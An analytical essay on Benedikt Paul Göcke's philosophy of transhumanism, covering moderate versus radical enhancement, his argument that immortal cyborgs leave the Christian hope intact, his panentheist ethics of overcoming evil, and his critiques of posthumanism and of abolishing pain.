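# Benedikt Paul Göcke on radical transhumanism, posthuman life and salvation by technology

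## Moderate and radical transhumanism: the distinction of 2017 and 2018

Transhumanism is the view that human beings may or should use science and technology to change and improve their own biological nature. Its adherents hope that gene editing, drugs, implants and prostheses will bring sharper minds, longer lives and, most ambitiously, bodies that no longer die of old age. Benedikt Paul Göcke, a German philosopher and Catholic theologian, has argued since 2017 that Christian faith gives no ground for rejecting this programme, and that Christians have good reason to support part of it. He is Professor of the Philosophy of Religion and Philosophy of Science at Bochum and a research fellow at Oxford's Ian Ramsey Centre, according to Ruhr-University Bochum's *Professor Dr. Dr. Benedikt Paul Göcke*. Wikipedia's *Benedikt Paul Göcke* dates the chair to 2019 and lists his fields as metaphysics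 and the philosophy of science, transhumanism and the ethics of digitisation, and German Idealism.

The terms "enhancement" and "eschatology" recur throughout the debate. An enhancement is a technical change that improves a human capacity rather than treating a disease. A drug that improves memory is an enhancement when given to a healthy student but a treatment when given to a dementia patient. Eschatology is the part of theology concerned with the final destiny of persons and of the world, which for Christians means resurrection and life with God. Transhumanists who promise an end to death are also making claims about that destiny, sometimes in openly religious language, and this explains much of the theologians' interest.

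In April 2017, the Franz Hitze Haus, a Catholic academy in Münster, and Göcke's junior professorship in Bochum held a conference on transhumanism with speakers from six countries. The papers became a German volume of nineteen chapters, *Designobjekt Mensch* ("The human being as an object of design"). The introduction by Göcke and Meier-Hamidi (2018) describes reactions to transhumanism that range from naive approval to wholesale rejection. The contributors also disagree widely. Stefan Sorgner wants individuals to have as much freedom as possible to use new technologies, while Daniel Came sees transhumanism as an immortality myth for a secular age. Katharina Klöcker fears that the attempt to abolish all contingency could replace the human subject with a biological puppet. Göcke's own chapter takes a position between these and begins by dividing transhumanism into two kinds.

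### The two theses

Radical transhumanism, as Göcke and Meier-Hamidi summarise the chapter, demands that human beings cross the biological limits of their nature through qualitative modifications, which give them something that human beings do not have at all. Moderate transhumanism accepts as morally legitimate only quantitative improvements, which give people more of something they already have.

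The radical thesis is a demand, while the moderate one is a permission with a limit, so the two don't cover every position. Someone who thought a new sense organ acceptable, but nobody's duty, would hold neither. This gap will matter for reading what Göcke wrote in 2017.

The chapter then examines philosophical arguments for and against the moderate agenda. Göcke finds that the objections do not fully convince and that good reasons favour the agenda, at least within a utilitarian ethics that judges actions by how much well-being they produce. The objections may still carry some weight, and the reasons in favour move only readers who accept the utilitarian standard, which Catholic moral teaching does not. The summary also contains no argument against the radical thesis, and Göcke's defence of what moderate transhumanism permits does not justify its limits.

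The utilitarian standard would help little with that second job. If a new sense added more to human well-being than a better memory did, a utilitarian would prefer the new sense. The reasoning that Göcke attributes to transhumanists in *Panentheism, Transhumanism, and the Problem of Evil* (2019) shows the problem. They begin from a duty to help people who suffer from disease, and observe that modern medicine already raises well-being by technical means. They add that nobody has defined a normal level of well-being that suffices for a good life. They conclude that there is "no normative upper limit", and that people should raise well-being as far as they can, if this is feasible, all things considered, and breaks no other moral principle. No step in this argument depends on whether the improved trait is old or new. Anyone who wants to stop at quantitative improvements needs a further premise,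 perhaps about risk or about some good other than well-being.

### Biological and metaphysical nature

Göcke has largely ruled out one candidate for such a premise, that radical change would destroy human nature. In a note to the 2019 paper, he separates the biological nature of human beings, meaning the body and the genome, from their metaphysical nature, which is whatever is conceptually independent of the biological, such as autonomy and self-consciousness. A property belongs to our metaphysical nature if a being with a different biology could have it. Self-consciousness qualifies because a self-conscious being with another genome, or another number of limbs, is conceivable. On this account, transhumanists aim to change only our biological nature.

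This distinction is independent of the one between moderate and radical transhumanism. A person with a wholly new sense would clearly be a product of radical transhumanism, but she would keep all of her metaphysical nature. Radical enhancement, in the 2018 sense, therefore need not destroy what makes someone a person, and its opponents cannot assume that it does.

Although self-consciousness does not conceptually require one particular kind of brain, it could still change when a surgeon alters the brain it currently depends on. In *Weak transhumanism*, Cian Brennan (2023), a philosopher at Glasgow, discusses patients with Parkinson's disease or obsessive-compulsive disorder who received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes act on the brain. Brennan reports that some of them got relief from their symptoms but also acquired new dispositions, felt unlike themselves, and wondered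 whether the new traits came from them or from the device. These were treatments, and Brennan expects people who actively seek a psychological change to be better prepared for it. Still, the cases show that a purely biological intervention can affect a person's sense that her actions are her own.

Johannes Grössl, a theologian who also wrote for the 2018 volume, argues that theologians can accept transhumanism only if it leaves alone three features that Christian theology considers essential to human persons: they are moral subjects, they are made for relationships with others, and they can think of God and accept revelation in faith. He draws the moral boundary around these traits, so it does not matter whether a change elsewhere is large, small or entirely new. Göcke's moderate thesis, whose moral point is less obvious, is instead defined by the type of change and names no protected traits.

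### Four cases

How well does the line between quantity and quality sort actual proposals? Four examples, none of them Göcke's, give an idea.

A drug that let an average person recall twice as many names would clearly be a moderate enhancement. Everybody has a memory, and some people's memories are already far better than others'. Extending life to 120 years would also be moderate, since the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment reached 122 without any enhancement.

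Echolocation, the bat's ability to find its way by the echoes of its own calls, is not one of the five or so familiar human senses, but some blind people click their tongues and judge from the echo where a wall or a parked car stands. Whether bat-like echolocation would be a new sense or very good hearing depends on how finely one divides up human capacities. The change is quantitative if the capacity is described as "perceiving one's surroundings by sound" and qualitative if it is described as "navigating in flight by ultrasound". A sense for magnetic fields, such as migrating birds have, would be a cleaner example of something new, although a transhumanist could still say that people already have a sense of direction and would merely get a better one.

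A life without natural death is even harder to classify. It can be described as a lifespan that continues the series of 80, 120 and 500 years without an upper limit, or as the loss of mortality, which is as deep a change in kind as a living thing could undergo. In the 2018 wording, the radical thesis involves both crossing a biological limit and a qualitative modification. An endlessly prolonged life clearly crosses a biological limit, but whether it is a qualitative modification is open to dispute. Göcke's 2017 article does not settle the question, since it is a plea for moderate transhumanism and its case study is an immortal cyborg.

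### Many moderate steps

According to a well-known argument, moderate enhancement becomes radical if repeated often enough. Brennan uses a version of this argument against the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who distinguishes the two by degree. For Agar, moderate enhancements improve significant abilities to a level within or just beyond what is currently possible for human beings, and radical ones go far beyond it.

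Agar accepts the first kind and rejects the second, for reasons that Brennan sets out at length. A radically enhanced person would find her earlier life dull and irrelevant and lose her connection to her past self. Enhanced "post-persons" might claim a higher moral status and treat everyone else roughly as people now treat animals. Ordinary scientists would no longer understand the best science, and ordinary sport would no longer be interesting.

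Brennan replies that all these losses presuppose a sudden leap by unenhanced adults. A society could instead take one moderate step, wait until the new range of abilities has become normal, and let each later generation do the same. The total change would eventually be radical by the standard of an unenhanced human, though nobody would have lived through a radical change. Children of the later generations pose a difficulty, because they are born unenhanced and would need the whole accumulated package. Brennan therefore adds conditions. Any new enhancement must have only a moderate effect measured against the person's own baseline, which counts from the age of two, and some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood, when there is little settled identity to lose. Each generation may also decide to stop, and society should not take the next step if the only one available is radical.

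The argument works against a line based on degree. If every step is acceptable, and the acceptability of a step depends only on its distance from the current norm, then acceptable steps can add up to any amount of enhancement. Brennan considers the objection that this is just the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand turns a non-heap into a heap, and answers that people recognise heaps, and radical enhancements, without knowing exactly where they begin. That seems right, but Göcke can give the same answer, since a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side.

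Göcke distinguishes moderate from radical transhumanism by the kind of modification, and Brennan's argument is weaker against a distinction of this type. Adding any number of years to a life only makes it longer, and no series of improvements in running speed produces a new sense. For traits like these, a moderate transhumanist in Göcke's sense can accept every one of Brennan's steps without ever arriving at a qualitative modification.

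Göcke's criterion makes "moderate" a broad category. Brennan lists running at 100 miles an hour and living for a thousand years among the standard examples of radical enhancement, along with telepathy and uploading minds to computers. Göcke would class the first two as moderate because they are quantitative improvements of existing traits. Uploading belongs to technological posthumanism, which aims to leave biological existence behind altogether. A faint sense of magnetic north, however, would be radical for Göcke, even though it would not disturb anyone's identity or moral status. Agar might well count it as moderate.

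A more serious difficulty concerns new capacities that are built out of old ones. Human hearing, for example, stops at about 20 kilohertz, and many bats call well above that. One generation could raise the limit slightly, the next could help the brain compare the timing of two sounds more precisely, and a third could make tongue clicks louder and shorter. Each step improves an existing trait, but after enough of them people could find moths in the dark by echolocation. If that is a new sense, then a series of quantitative improvements has produced a qualitative modification, and Brennan's argument does reach Göcke's line.

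Göcke could respond by comparing the end of the series with today's human body and ignoring the intermediate norms. But then he would have to oppose some quantitative improvements because of where they lead, and the moderate thesis contains no such restriction. Or he could deny that any new capacity has appeared and call the result excellent hearing. That keeps the permission for quantitative improvements simple but leaves radical transhumanism with few examples, since almost any capacity can be described broadly enough to count as an old one. The distinction in kind still works for lifespan and running speed. For the senses, and probably for much of cognition, it needs a theory of what counts as one trait, which the 2018 definitions do not include.

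It is also doubtful that newness is what worries people about enhancement. Brennan's checklist for radical enhancement begins with "a new or extended capacity" that no unenhanced human could have, so it does not separate new capacities from extended ones as Göcke does. The other three criteria are a change in moral status, a significant change in vulnerability, and a loss of the ability of enhanced and unenhanced people to relate to one another. A thousand-year life could meet all four criteria without adding a new trait.

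### What Christians may do and what they should do

The weakness of the boundary would be a serious problem if Göcke's whole case rested on it. The article that opened the discussion, "Christian Cyborgs: A Plea for a Moderate Transhumanism", in Faith and Philosophy's *Volume 34, Issue 3 (2017)*, suggests that it does not. In the abstract, Göcke claims that Christians can in principle fully endorse the transhumanist agenda, because nothing in Christian faith contradicts it, and that, given certain plausible moral assumptions, they should endorse a moderate enhancement of human nature.

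The first claim is that the entire transhumanist agenda is compatible with Christian faith, so a single real contradiction would refute it. It does not follow that Christians should pursue that agenda, because an act that Christian doctrine permits is not necessarily one Christians should do. The second claim is a recommendation that covers only moderate enhancement, and it needs moral premises that do not follow from the absence of a contradiction. Göcke therefore allows Christians to support some enhancements beyond the moderate ones, such as a magnetic sense, but does not say they have a duty to do so.

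This is more permissive than the moderate thesis of 2018, which accepts *only* quantitative improvements as morally legitimate. The two are consistent if an act can conflict with no article of faith and still be morally wrong. Few acts would fit that description, however, because Christianity has its own moral teachings, which a serious wrong would normally violate too. A simpler reading is that in 2018 Göcke chose the moderate thesis as the part of transhumanism he could defend by philosophical argument, without withdrawing the wider permission.

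Göcke argues that Christianity can support the whole transhumanist agenda, but his claim that it should do so covers only the moderate part. Readers easily confuse the two claims. Mørch (2026), in *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*, presents him as arguing that Christianity can support a moderate transhumanism, which is true but omits that it can, on his view, support the radical part too. A critic who shows that moderate enhancement slides into radical enhancement raises a problem for Göcke's recommendation, which might turn out to recommend more than he intended. This criticism doesn't affect his claim about what Christianity can support, because that claim already includes radical enhancement. To refute it, a critic would have to find something in Christian belief that an enhanced life contradicts, and the obvious place to look is the hope of life after death.

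## Immortal cyborgs and the Christian hope: the argument of 2017

A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a living being with technical devices built into its body. Under a loose definition, anyone with a pacemaker is a cyborg. At the end of "Christian Cyborgs", Göcke imagines Christians whose bodies technology has improved so much that they are no longer subject to natural death. He concludes that their existence would not affect the Christian hope of immortality in the presence of God.

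Transhumanists often describe aims that seem to compete with the Christian hope. Göcke and Meier-Hamidi list several of these "promises of salvation", which they think could have come straight from Hollywood. They include an immortality that seems almost within reach and limitless pleasure from mixtures of drugs. Some transhumanists promise a virtual existence free from the limits of the body, and others an eternal life as a perfected cyborg, full of nanoprobes and implants. Göcke concludes that none of this amounts to what Christians expect from God or prevents people from receiving what God promises. The first would give Christianity a rival, and the second would give Christians a strong reason to refuse what transhumanists offer.

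### The steps of the argument

The article's abstract gives this conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The steps below are a reconstruction from the abstract and two passages of the article that the Berkeley theologian Ted Peters quotes in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024).

1. An immortal Christian cyborg has a body that neither old age nor disease will kill. She is still a free and autonomous moral agent.
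2. What she gains is more time in the present world, perhaps with better health and sharper senses.
3. Christians hope for immortality in the presence of God, which they expect as God's gift.
4. More time in the present world is not the presence of God, however much of it there is. Her technology therefore does not supply what Christians hope for.
5. Whether God gives a person this immortality does not depend on how long she has lived or what her body is made of. Her technology therefore does not remove what Christians hope for.
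6. So the existence of such cyborgs has no impact on the Christian hope.

The second half of step 1 comes from one of the passages in Peters, where Göcke says that no enhancement, internal or external, temporary or permanent, may conflict with the character of human beings as free and autonomous moral agents. This condition matters because Christians usually understand faith as something a person can refuse. An implant that made its owner believe, or made her unable to do wrong, would raise a different theological problem from one that kept her arteries clear.

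In the other passage, Göcke finds "no theological reason" against quantitatively enhancing features of human nature within moderate transhumanism. The argument about cyborgs doesn't depend on that restriction, because steps 4 and 5 are equally plausible whether a life without natural death is a very long life or a new kind of life.

Mørch also takes irrelevance to be the core of Göcke's position, and objects that transhumanism has its own doctrine of salvation. This objection would matter most for step 2, which describes the cyborg as gaining only time.

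### Why more time is not enough

Step 4 is the part of the argument directed against enthusiasts. They might reply that religion always promised a life with no end, and that technology will merely deliver it sooner.

A cyborg who has lived for a million years in excellent health may still be on bad terms with her sister, regret something she did in her first century, and wonder whether God exists. Peters calls such a life an "unredeemed immortality". He thinks it would make humanity's fallen state and estrangement from God permanent, whereas resurrection brings eternal life with God. Göcke and Peters both deny that technology can provide salvation, but Peters's reason is less neutral than step 4, because he thinks the extra years would prolong something bad.

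Boethius, a Christian philosopher of the sixth century, argued that God is eternal in the sense of having the whole of an unlimited life at once. A world without beginning or end would not be eternal in this sense, because it would exist one moment after another, with its past gone and its future not yet there. Christians don't have to accept this account, and many modern theologians reject it. But for anyone who does, step 4 follows quickly, since adding years to a life only adds more moments that come one after another.

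A case for step 4 can also start from what death does to the living. Sławkowski-Rode (2024), in *Transhumanism, Immortality, and Transcendence*, argues that transhumanists misunderstand the hope for an afterlife. Death threatens the objectivity of the meanings and values around which people organise their lives. Religious believers answer this threat by hoping for a transcendent reality in which moral tensions are resolved, and "mere deathlessness" does not provide one. For example, a man may betray a friend and not apologise before the friend dies. Becoming immortal would give the man unlimited time but nobody to apologise to. Sławkowski-Rode adds that the outlook he recommends can take secular forms, so a reader need not be a Christian to find deathlessness insufficient.

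The example of the dead friend also shows a simpler difference between the two hopes. Life extension does nothing for the roughly hundred billion people who have already died. Plough's *The Immortality Machine* finds it encouraging that atheist transhumanists are hostile to death, since Paul calls death the last enemy that Christ will destroy. But Paul also expects the dead to rise, and a technology that kept everyone now living alive for ever would prevent future deaths but not undo past ones. This difference seems to be the strongest support for step 4, because it doesn't depend on a theory of eternity or a view about how happy the cyborgs would be.

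Limitless pleasure, which is unlike the other promises of 2018, fails for a similar reason. A drug could make someone feel permanently blissful without changing her relationship to God or to anyone else.

### What believers might fear

Göcke directs step 5 against Christians who worry that technology could take salvation away. Some discussions encourage this worry by presenting the matter as a choice. In Patheos' *Radical Life Extension?*, readers may tick one of four boxes: natural death as the end of all consciousness, radical life extension in the present body, a conscious life in the computer cloud, or bodily resurrection. *Radical life extension, cybernetic immortality, and techno-salvation. Really?* (2018), an article in the journal Dialog, likewise asks whether to trust the technological promise or God's promise of resurrection.

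If Göcke is right, a Christian can accept treatment against ageing and still hope for the resurrection, just as she can when she takes antibiotics. Modern medicine and sanitation have more than doubled average life expectancy since 1800, and few Christians think that somebody who dies at 85 has a weaker claim on God's promise than somebody who died at 35. It is hard to see why dying at 850 would weaken that claim. But she can't place in the technology the trust she owes to God, and on that point the Dialog article's question remains fair.

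Göcke's argument does not answer every Christian objection to immortal cyborgs. University of Divinity's *Resurrection superior to immortal cyborgs* reports a talk by Godde, a theology lecturer who regards cures, prosthetics and longer lives as uncontroversial. She rejects the goal of replacing the natural body with a fabricated one that is immune to death, on theological, philosophical, social and ethical grounds. Göcke's argument addresses at most the theological ones. For example, if only rich people could afford the new bodies, that would be equally unjust whether or not everyone could still hope for heaven.

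The word "hope" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either what people hope for or their hoping. Göcke's conclusion is persuasive about what people hope for, but as a claim about their hoping it is partly a prediction about psychology and could easily be false. Someone who expects to live for thousands of years may put off thinking about God for most of them. Ron Cole-Turner's chapter in the 2018 volume suggests a deeper conflict. As Göcke and Meier-Hamidi summarise it, transhumanists mainly want to prolong and improve the present self, while the Christian tradition asks people to let go of the earthly self in the hope of becoming a new one. People who have spent centuries preserving themselves might find it harder to let go.

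Göcke could answer that wealth and good health already distract people from God, and that Christians don't conclude that they should stay poor and ill, though some monks did conclude roughly that they should stay poor. This reply is reasonable, but in making it he would concede that the cyborgs may affect Christian life after all.

The Book of Genesis offers a more direct objection. After Adam and Eve disobey God, he sends them out of the garden so that they cannot eat from the tree of life and live for ever. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, read this as an act of mercy, because death put an end to sin. On his reading, an endless earthly life would harm a sinner, so Christians would have a reason from within their faith to avoid it. Göcke's best answer is probably the condition in step 1 that the cyborg remains free. She can therefore repent at any age, and her sin need not last as long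 as she does. That weakens the objection, but a Christian who agrees with Irenaeus will still think the extra years carry a risk.

### Not ageing and not dying

Göcke's cyborgs know no *natural* death, which leaves accidents, murder and war. A rough calculation, which is not Göcke's, gives an idea of how much this matters. Assume that a cyborg never ages or falls ill but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident every year, which is about the right order of magnitude for rich countries today. Her chance of surviving *n* years is then

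(1 − 1/2,000)^*n*

The cyborg's chance of surviving is 61% for 1,000 years, 37% for 2,000 years and about 0.7% for 10,000 years. Her average survival is 2,000 years, which is very long by ordinary standards but no closer to living for ever than 80 years is. Reducing the annual risk to one in a million would raise the average to a million years, but she would still almost certainly die at some point.

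A fatal accident is certain eventually if the yearly risk stays constant, but not if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough. If engineers halved it every century, for example, the cyborg would face a risk of about 5% in the first century, 2.5% in the second, and so on. These figures never add up to more than 10%, so she would have about a 90% chance of never dying in an accident.

Probably nobody could keep this up forever. Church Life Journal's *Transhumanism's Exploitation of the Basic Human Need for Radical Transformation* points out that human beings depend on a physical world in which everything decays, and spare parts and safety systems belong to that world too. Still, this is a claim about physics and engineering, and a theological argument would be awkward if it depended on it.

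### A being that could never die

Step 5 is easy to defend for a cyborg who will eventually die. If she dies in an accident after 2,000 years or so, she is then in the same situation as every other dead Christian. Technology has delayed her death but has not otherwise changed her hope for what comes after it.

A cyborg who could never die is a harder case. Step 4 still holds for her, because her endless life would be spent in this world. But if people can enter God's presence only by dying, she never will, and the fearful believer would be right that technology had deprived her of what Christians hope for.

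However, Christians have a good reason to deny that God can bring a person to her final state only through death. In 1 Corinthians 15, Paul writes that not everyone will die but everyone will be changed, including people who are still alive when the last trumpet sounds. The unkillable cyborg would be in the same position as those survivors. The argument therefore needs the premise that God can transform the living as well as raise the dead, and that no technology could prevent this, but it doesn't need the fact that accidents happen.

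One might also doubt that such a being would still be human. *Enhancing the Imago Dei* says that in the Christian view embodiment, including vulnerability and finitude, is essential to human nature, and it connects this with the belief in bodily resurrection. But if finitude included having to die, the risen would not be human either, because Paul says that the mortal body will put on immortality. Finitude must therefore mean something else, perhaps that a human being remains a limited creature who depends on God. A cyborg whom no accident could kill would still be finite in this sense, even if she mistakenly believed otherwise.

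Christians who believe that God acts in the world can easily accept the premise about transforming the living. It fits less well with the panentheism that Göcke defends two years later, the view that the world is in God while God is more than the world. In the 2019 paper he holds that God grounds the world without being related to it as a cause, so God could not step in from outside and end the cyborg's earthly life. Göcke might describe her transformation as a change within God, since he says that a panentheist can understand creation only as a free self-transformation of the divine being.

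That reply raises another difficulty. If the world is part of God, the immortal cyborg is already in God while she lives in the world. "In the presence of God" must then mean more than being in God if it is to distinguish eternal life from a merely endless one. Göcke returned to the relation between transhumanism and belief in God in *Transhumanismus und der Glaube an Gott* (2020), an essay for a volume that grew out of a 2019 symposium in Rödermark. In the panentheism paper, technology has the religious task of helping to overcome evil, which it did not have in the argument about cyborgs.

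## Overcoming evil and leaving biology behind: the papers of 2019 and 2021

The panentheism paper appeared in June 2019 in an issue of the European Journal for Philosophy of Religion, *Alternative Concepts of God*, edited by Andrei Buckareff and Yujin Nagasawa. Göcke had argued in 2017 that Christian faith leaves room for transhumanism, but in this paper claimed a closer connection: "The metaphysics of panentheism leads to the ethics of transhumanism."

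### From the world in God to the duty to improve it

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The world is part of God.
2. The history of the world is therefore God's own life.
3. Human beings act freely and can change the course of history.
4. They therefore help to determine God's life and are responsible for how it continues.
5. The purpose of the world and of rational beings is to enjoy what is good and beautiful and to bring it about wherever possible.
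6. Applied science can increase well-being and widen the range of goals that people can pursue.
7. People should therefore use science to improve themselves and their surroundings, so that evil "shall no longer be part of the divine being".

For step 1, Göcke relies on the idea that God is infinite and has nothing outside himself. If the world existed alongside God, God would not include everything. But Göcke also wants God to be more than the world, so he borrows a distinction from Karl Christian Friedrich Krause, the German philosopher who introduced the word "panentheism" in 1828. "God-as-such" is the whole of reality, including the world. "God-in-Himself" is the ground on which the world depends. This is roughly like the sea, which includes its waves, while the waves depend on its water.

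Step 2 has the odd consequence that when a biologist learns something about a beetle, God, as the biologist, learns something about God, as the beetle. God therefore becomes aware of himself through the growth of science, and science has a religious meaning even before anyone uses it for enhancement.

Steps 3 and 4 require that there be many human beings who make their own decisions. In a note, Göcke says that panentheism entails both priority monism, on which one thing is basic and everything else depends on it, and existence monism, on which only one concrete thing exists. Priority monism allows free human beings to be dependent parts of God. But if existence monism is true, there are strictly speaking no such beings and only God can bear the responsibility, so the argument works better without existence monism.

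The first ethical claim is step 5, which Göcke lists among the basic assumptions of panentheism. It doesn't follow from the claim that the world is in God, since somebody could accept steps 1 to 4 and conclude that people should interfere with God's life as little as possible. A Christian who thinks that God and the world are separate can also accept steps 5 and 6 and arrive at almost the same duty. Panentheism mainly changes whose lives are affected. A doctor who cures a child of malaria improves the child's life on any view, and for Göcke she improves God's life too.

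The duty also extends beyond human enhancement. Göcke wants to increase well-being in every part of the cosmos that can feel, which presumably includes animals, and to improve the environment as well as the body.

### Why the world was not created out of nothing

Most Christians believe that God made the world out of nothing and that it is distinct from its maker. The Fourth Lateran Council made this Catholic teaching in 1215. Göcke rejects this view because such a world would be the counterpart to God that step 1 rules out. If the world belongs to God's eternal being, God did not produce it as a separate thing, and nobody created it in the usual sense.

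He counts this as an advantage, since philosophers no longer have to explain how something could come from nothing. He cites Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who called creation the basic error of all metaphysics because no one had ever managed to conceive it properly. But the panentheist Philip Clayton thinks creation out of nothing is compatible with panentheism. Göcke concedes this only if "creation" means that God freely transforms himself.

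### Evil in the life of God

According to the usual argument from evil, an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect God who made the world from nothing, and could intervene in it, would not allow so much pointless suffering. This argument fails against Göcke's view only because he replaces that God with the God of panentheism, who, he says, did not make the world from nothing and does not act on it as a cause.

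Göcke then faces a different problem, because if history is God's life, wars, plagues and murders are part of that life. He accepts this but denies that these evils had to happen. He argues that things can go wrong wherever there is chance and freedom. God does not want evil but could rule it out only by abolishing both, which belong to God's essence.

For the same reason, Göcke can't promise that evil will ever be overcome. From a human perspective, he writes, the outcome depends on how the cosmos freely develops. One can go further than he does. As long as chance and freedom remain, evil could return to a world that no longer contained any. At best, people could bring about a world in which evil remains possible but doesn't happen.

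Göcke calls his solution practical, and it does tell people what to do about evil, but it offers less to those who have already suffered it. Technology can prevent further evil, but if history is God's life, the suffering of a child who died of plague in 1349 remains part of that life however well things go later.

### A life without biology

The 2019 paper is about improving embodied human beings. Göcke and Johannes Grössl discuss the hope of leaving the body behind in their introduction to a special issue on digitalisation. In *Anthropologie der Digitalisierung* (2021), they distinguish transhumanists, who want to improve human beings and their environment, from technological posthumanists, who hope for a virtual life free from the constraints and defects of the body.

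The usual proposal for reaching such a life is mind uploading, in which engineers would record how a person's brain works and run the same processes on a computer. According to functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. If so, a computer that worked exactly like a person's brain would have that person's kind of consciousness. Göcke and Grössl say only that a digital copy of a mind seems possible at first sight if functionalism is true. At the end of the introduction, they describe uploading as closer to a science-fiction thought experiment than to a realistic forecast.

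Their word "copy" raises a difficulty that functionalism doesn't remove. Functionalism might show that the copy was conscious, but it leaves open whether the copy would be the patient. If the scan left her original brain intact, she would get up from the table and still have to die one day, while something with her memories lived on in the computer.

Göcke and Grössl are more definite about superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far beyond human powers of knowledge and action. They state that creating it is possible at least in principle and could have grave consequences for humanity. Much of what they write about AI and religion is conditional. If the best arguments showed that some machines were self-conscious, theologians would have to revise their understanding of creation and work out whether, and in what role, such machines could share in God's saving action. Göcke and Grössl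 also consider a machine without biological sex that could carry out a priest's duties. Anyone who accepted it as a priest would have to admit that the priesthood does not require a particular biological sex. This is a pointed remark for a Catholic theologian to make, but they don't say that a machine could be a priest.

Göcke and Grössl ask whether artificial systems could live in loving communion with God, whether machines could give or receive sacraments, and whether technology perhaps even holds the key to human redemption. They do not answer the last question, but they describe two extremes that they want to get beyond. Some people fear that digital technology will destroy moral autonomy, the capacity for love and faith, or humanity itself. Others believe that *only* technical improvement of human nature can bring about the kingdom of God on earth or put human beings into a redeemed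 state. Göcke and Grössl hope for middle positions, and quote Paul's advice to test everything and keep what is good. They thus keep their distance from the idea that technology is the only key to redemption, but leave open whether it could be one of several.

Some contributors to the issue took firmer positions, which Göcke does not necessarily share. Georg Gasser argues that the idea of uploading relies on too thin a concept of mind. Tristan Dittrich argues that redemption is communion with God, which people can receive only as a gift.

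### May something else replace homo sapiens?

Göcke and Anna Sindermann examined posthumanism more closely in a chapter for *Dem Schmerz begegnen* (edited by Greschat and Jahnel, 2021), a volume of theological essays on pain. Göcke and Sindermann reconstruct an argument that human beings may reshape their species or leave it behind.

The argument begins with the claim that evolution could easily have taken another course. They define a thing as having "normative status" if it is as it should be because some intelligent agent made it that way. A machine has this status, but a heap of leaves blown together by the wind does not. They argue that Homo sapiens also lacks it, so nobody has a duty to preserve the species in its present form or to ensure that it continues, and what no duty forbids is allowed. They defend the premises as true, but accept that the permission would lapse if somebody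 showed that a divine will had intended and fixed the species' present form, or if the change violated basic moral principles.

Many Christians will want to use the exception about God's will. Göcke and Sindermann discuss a proposal that God guides genetic mutations through events at the quantum level, and reject it because of its metaphysical and scientific problems. This fits the 2019 paper's view that God does not act on the world as a cause. But Christians could say that God wanted beings who can know and love him, and did not mind about biological details such as how many fingers they had. They could then accept that biological change is permissible and still believe that God intended human persons.

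A further argument turns the permission into a duty. Self-conscious life is valuable in itself because it can know the truth, love others and do good, so people should secure its future and improve the abilities that make it valuable. Technology is a suitable means, so people should use it to improve homo sapiens *or* transcend it. Göcke and Sindermann call the reasoning sound on the posthumanists' assumptions. But even a reader who accepts the whole argument can fulfil this duty by improving human beings, without pursuing uploading.

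The argument has a harsher consequence for human beings if machines can be self-conscious. It implies a duty to protect self-conscious life, which at present only Homo sapiens is known to have. If artificial minds could think, love and act well, their survival would satisfy this duty even after the last human being had died. Killing people to make room for them would violate basic moral principles, so the second exception rules it out. But that exception doesn't obviously rule out a gradual replacement in which people stopped having children. A defender of humanity would need to show that human life has some value an equally capable successor would lack.

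The step from value to duty is also weak. Göcke and Sindermann's posthumanists reason that if the existence of self-conscious life is better than its absence, people must secure it whenever they have the choice. By similar reasoning, every couple who could have another happy child would have a duty to do so, which few people believe.

### A life without pain

The chapter mainly criticizes the hope of abolishing pain. Transhumanists argue that pain makes life worse, so people should use technology to prevent it completely where possible. Göcke and Sindermann object that not all pain makes life worse. Athletes may welcome the ache of hard training as a sign of progress, and people with pain asymbolia report feeling pain without being bothered by it. The transhumanist argument therefore applies at most to pain that people find unpleasant and evaluate negatively.

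Even then, "abolishing pain" can mean removing the signal that something is wrong with the body or mind, the unpleasant feeling, the negative evaluation, or all three. Göcke and Sindermann find none of these options fully convincing.

Anyone who has to look after herself needs the signal that pain provides. People who are born unable to feel pain often die young. An uploaded mind would need some equivalent, because it would still run on hardware that could break. A virtual person would not catch pneumonia, but she could die in a data centre fire. This is a modest but effective reply to posthumanists who hope to escape the body's fragility.

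The unpleasant feeling is a harder case. Göcke and Sindermann agree that doctors often have a moral duty to relieve it. But they think people can respond properly to some situations only if they feel bad about them, and that someone who could never feel bad would become estranged from the world and her own body. In another 2021 article, *A Life Without Pain?*, they conclude that eliminating pain completely would also eliminate the possibility of an authentic and self-conscious life.

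Göcke and Sindermann write that suffering shows people that the world is not as it should be and gives them a reason to change it. This is consistent with the hope of 2019. If people succeeded completely, nobody would suffer, but everyone should still keep the ability to suffer, just as a household can want both a working smoke alarm and no fires. Moral education would be a problem, however. On their account, people learn from their own suffering to recognise and care about the suffering of others. Those born into a world without evil would have to learn this in some other way, and they might one day need it, since evil would still be possible.

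### Does the argument of 2019 conflict with the one about cyborgs?

In 2017 Göcke concluded that even technology that abolished natural death would not affect the Christian hope of immortality in God's presence. In 2019 he gave technology a part in removing evil from God's life. At first sight, he had stopped treating technology as irrelevant to salvation and now thought it could help bring salvation about.

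Perhaps the conflict disappears because the 2019 argument is conditional on panentheism. That premise was controversial. "Against Mereological Panentheism", by Oliver Crisp in the same journal issue, attacks the idea that the world is a part of God in the ordinary sense of "part". Christians who reject panentheism can keep the conclusion about cyborgs and ignore the rest. This is less help to Göcke himself, who maintains that panentheism is scientifically, philosophically and theologically more adequate than any alternative. If he also still holds his 2017 view, he has to combine the two.

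There is little sign that Göcke changed his mind about the Christian hope, though he may have. The 2019 paper refers readers to "Christian Cyborgs" for a further analysis of transhumanism, and the chapter with Sindermann lists both papers in one footnote without mentioning any disagreement between them. Göcke also did not come to panentheism between the two papers, since he cites his own 2014 book in support of it.

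Göcke's recommendation did change. In 2017 he said that Christians should endorse a *moderate* enhancement of human nature. In the 2019 paper the word "moderate" appears only in the title of the older article, and the duty to use science against evil is not limited to quantitative improvements. On this point the 2019 paper is harder to reconcile with the 2017 plea for moderation than with the argument about cyborgs.

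The best way to reconcile the two accounts of technology is to distinguish what happens to the world from what happens to persons. A society that had eliminated disease, violence and poverty would have overcome much evil, but its members might still die without hope of anything after death. Göcke's 2017 argument concerns the life that God gives to persons, and nothing in the 2019 paper implies that technology could provide it.

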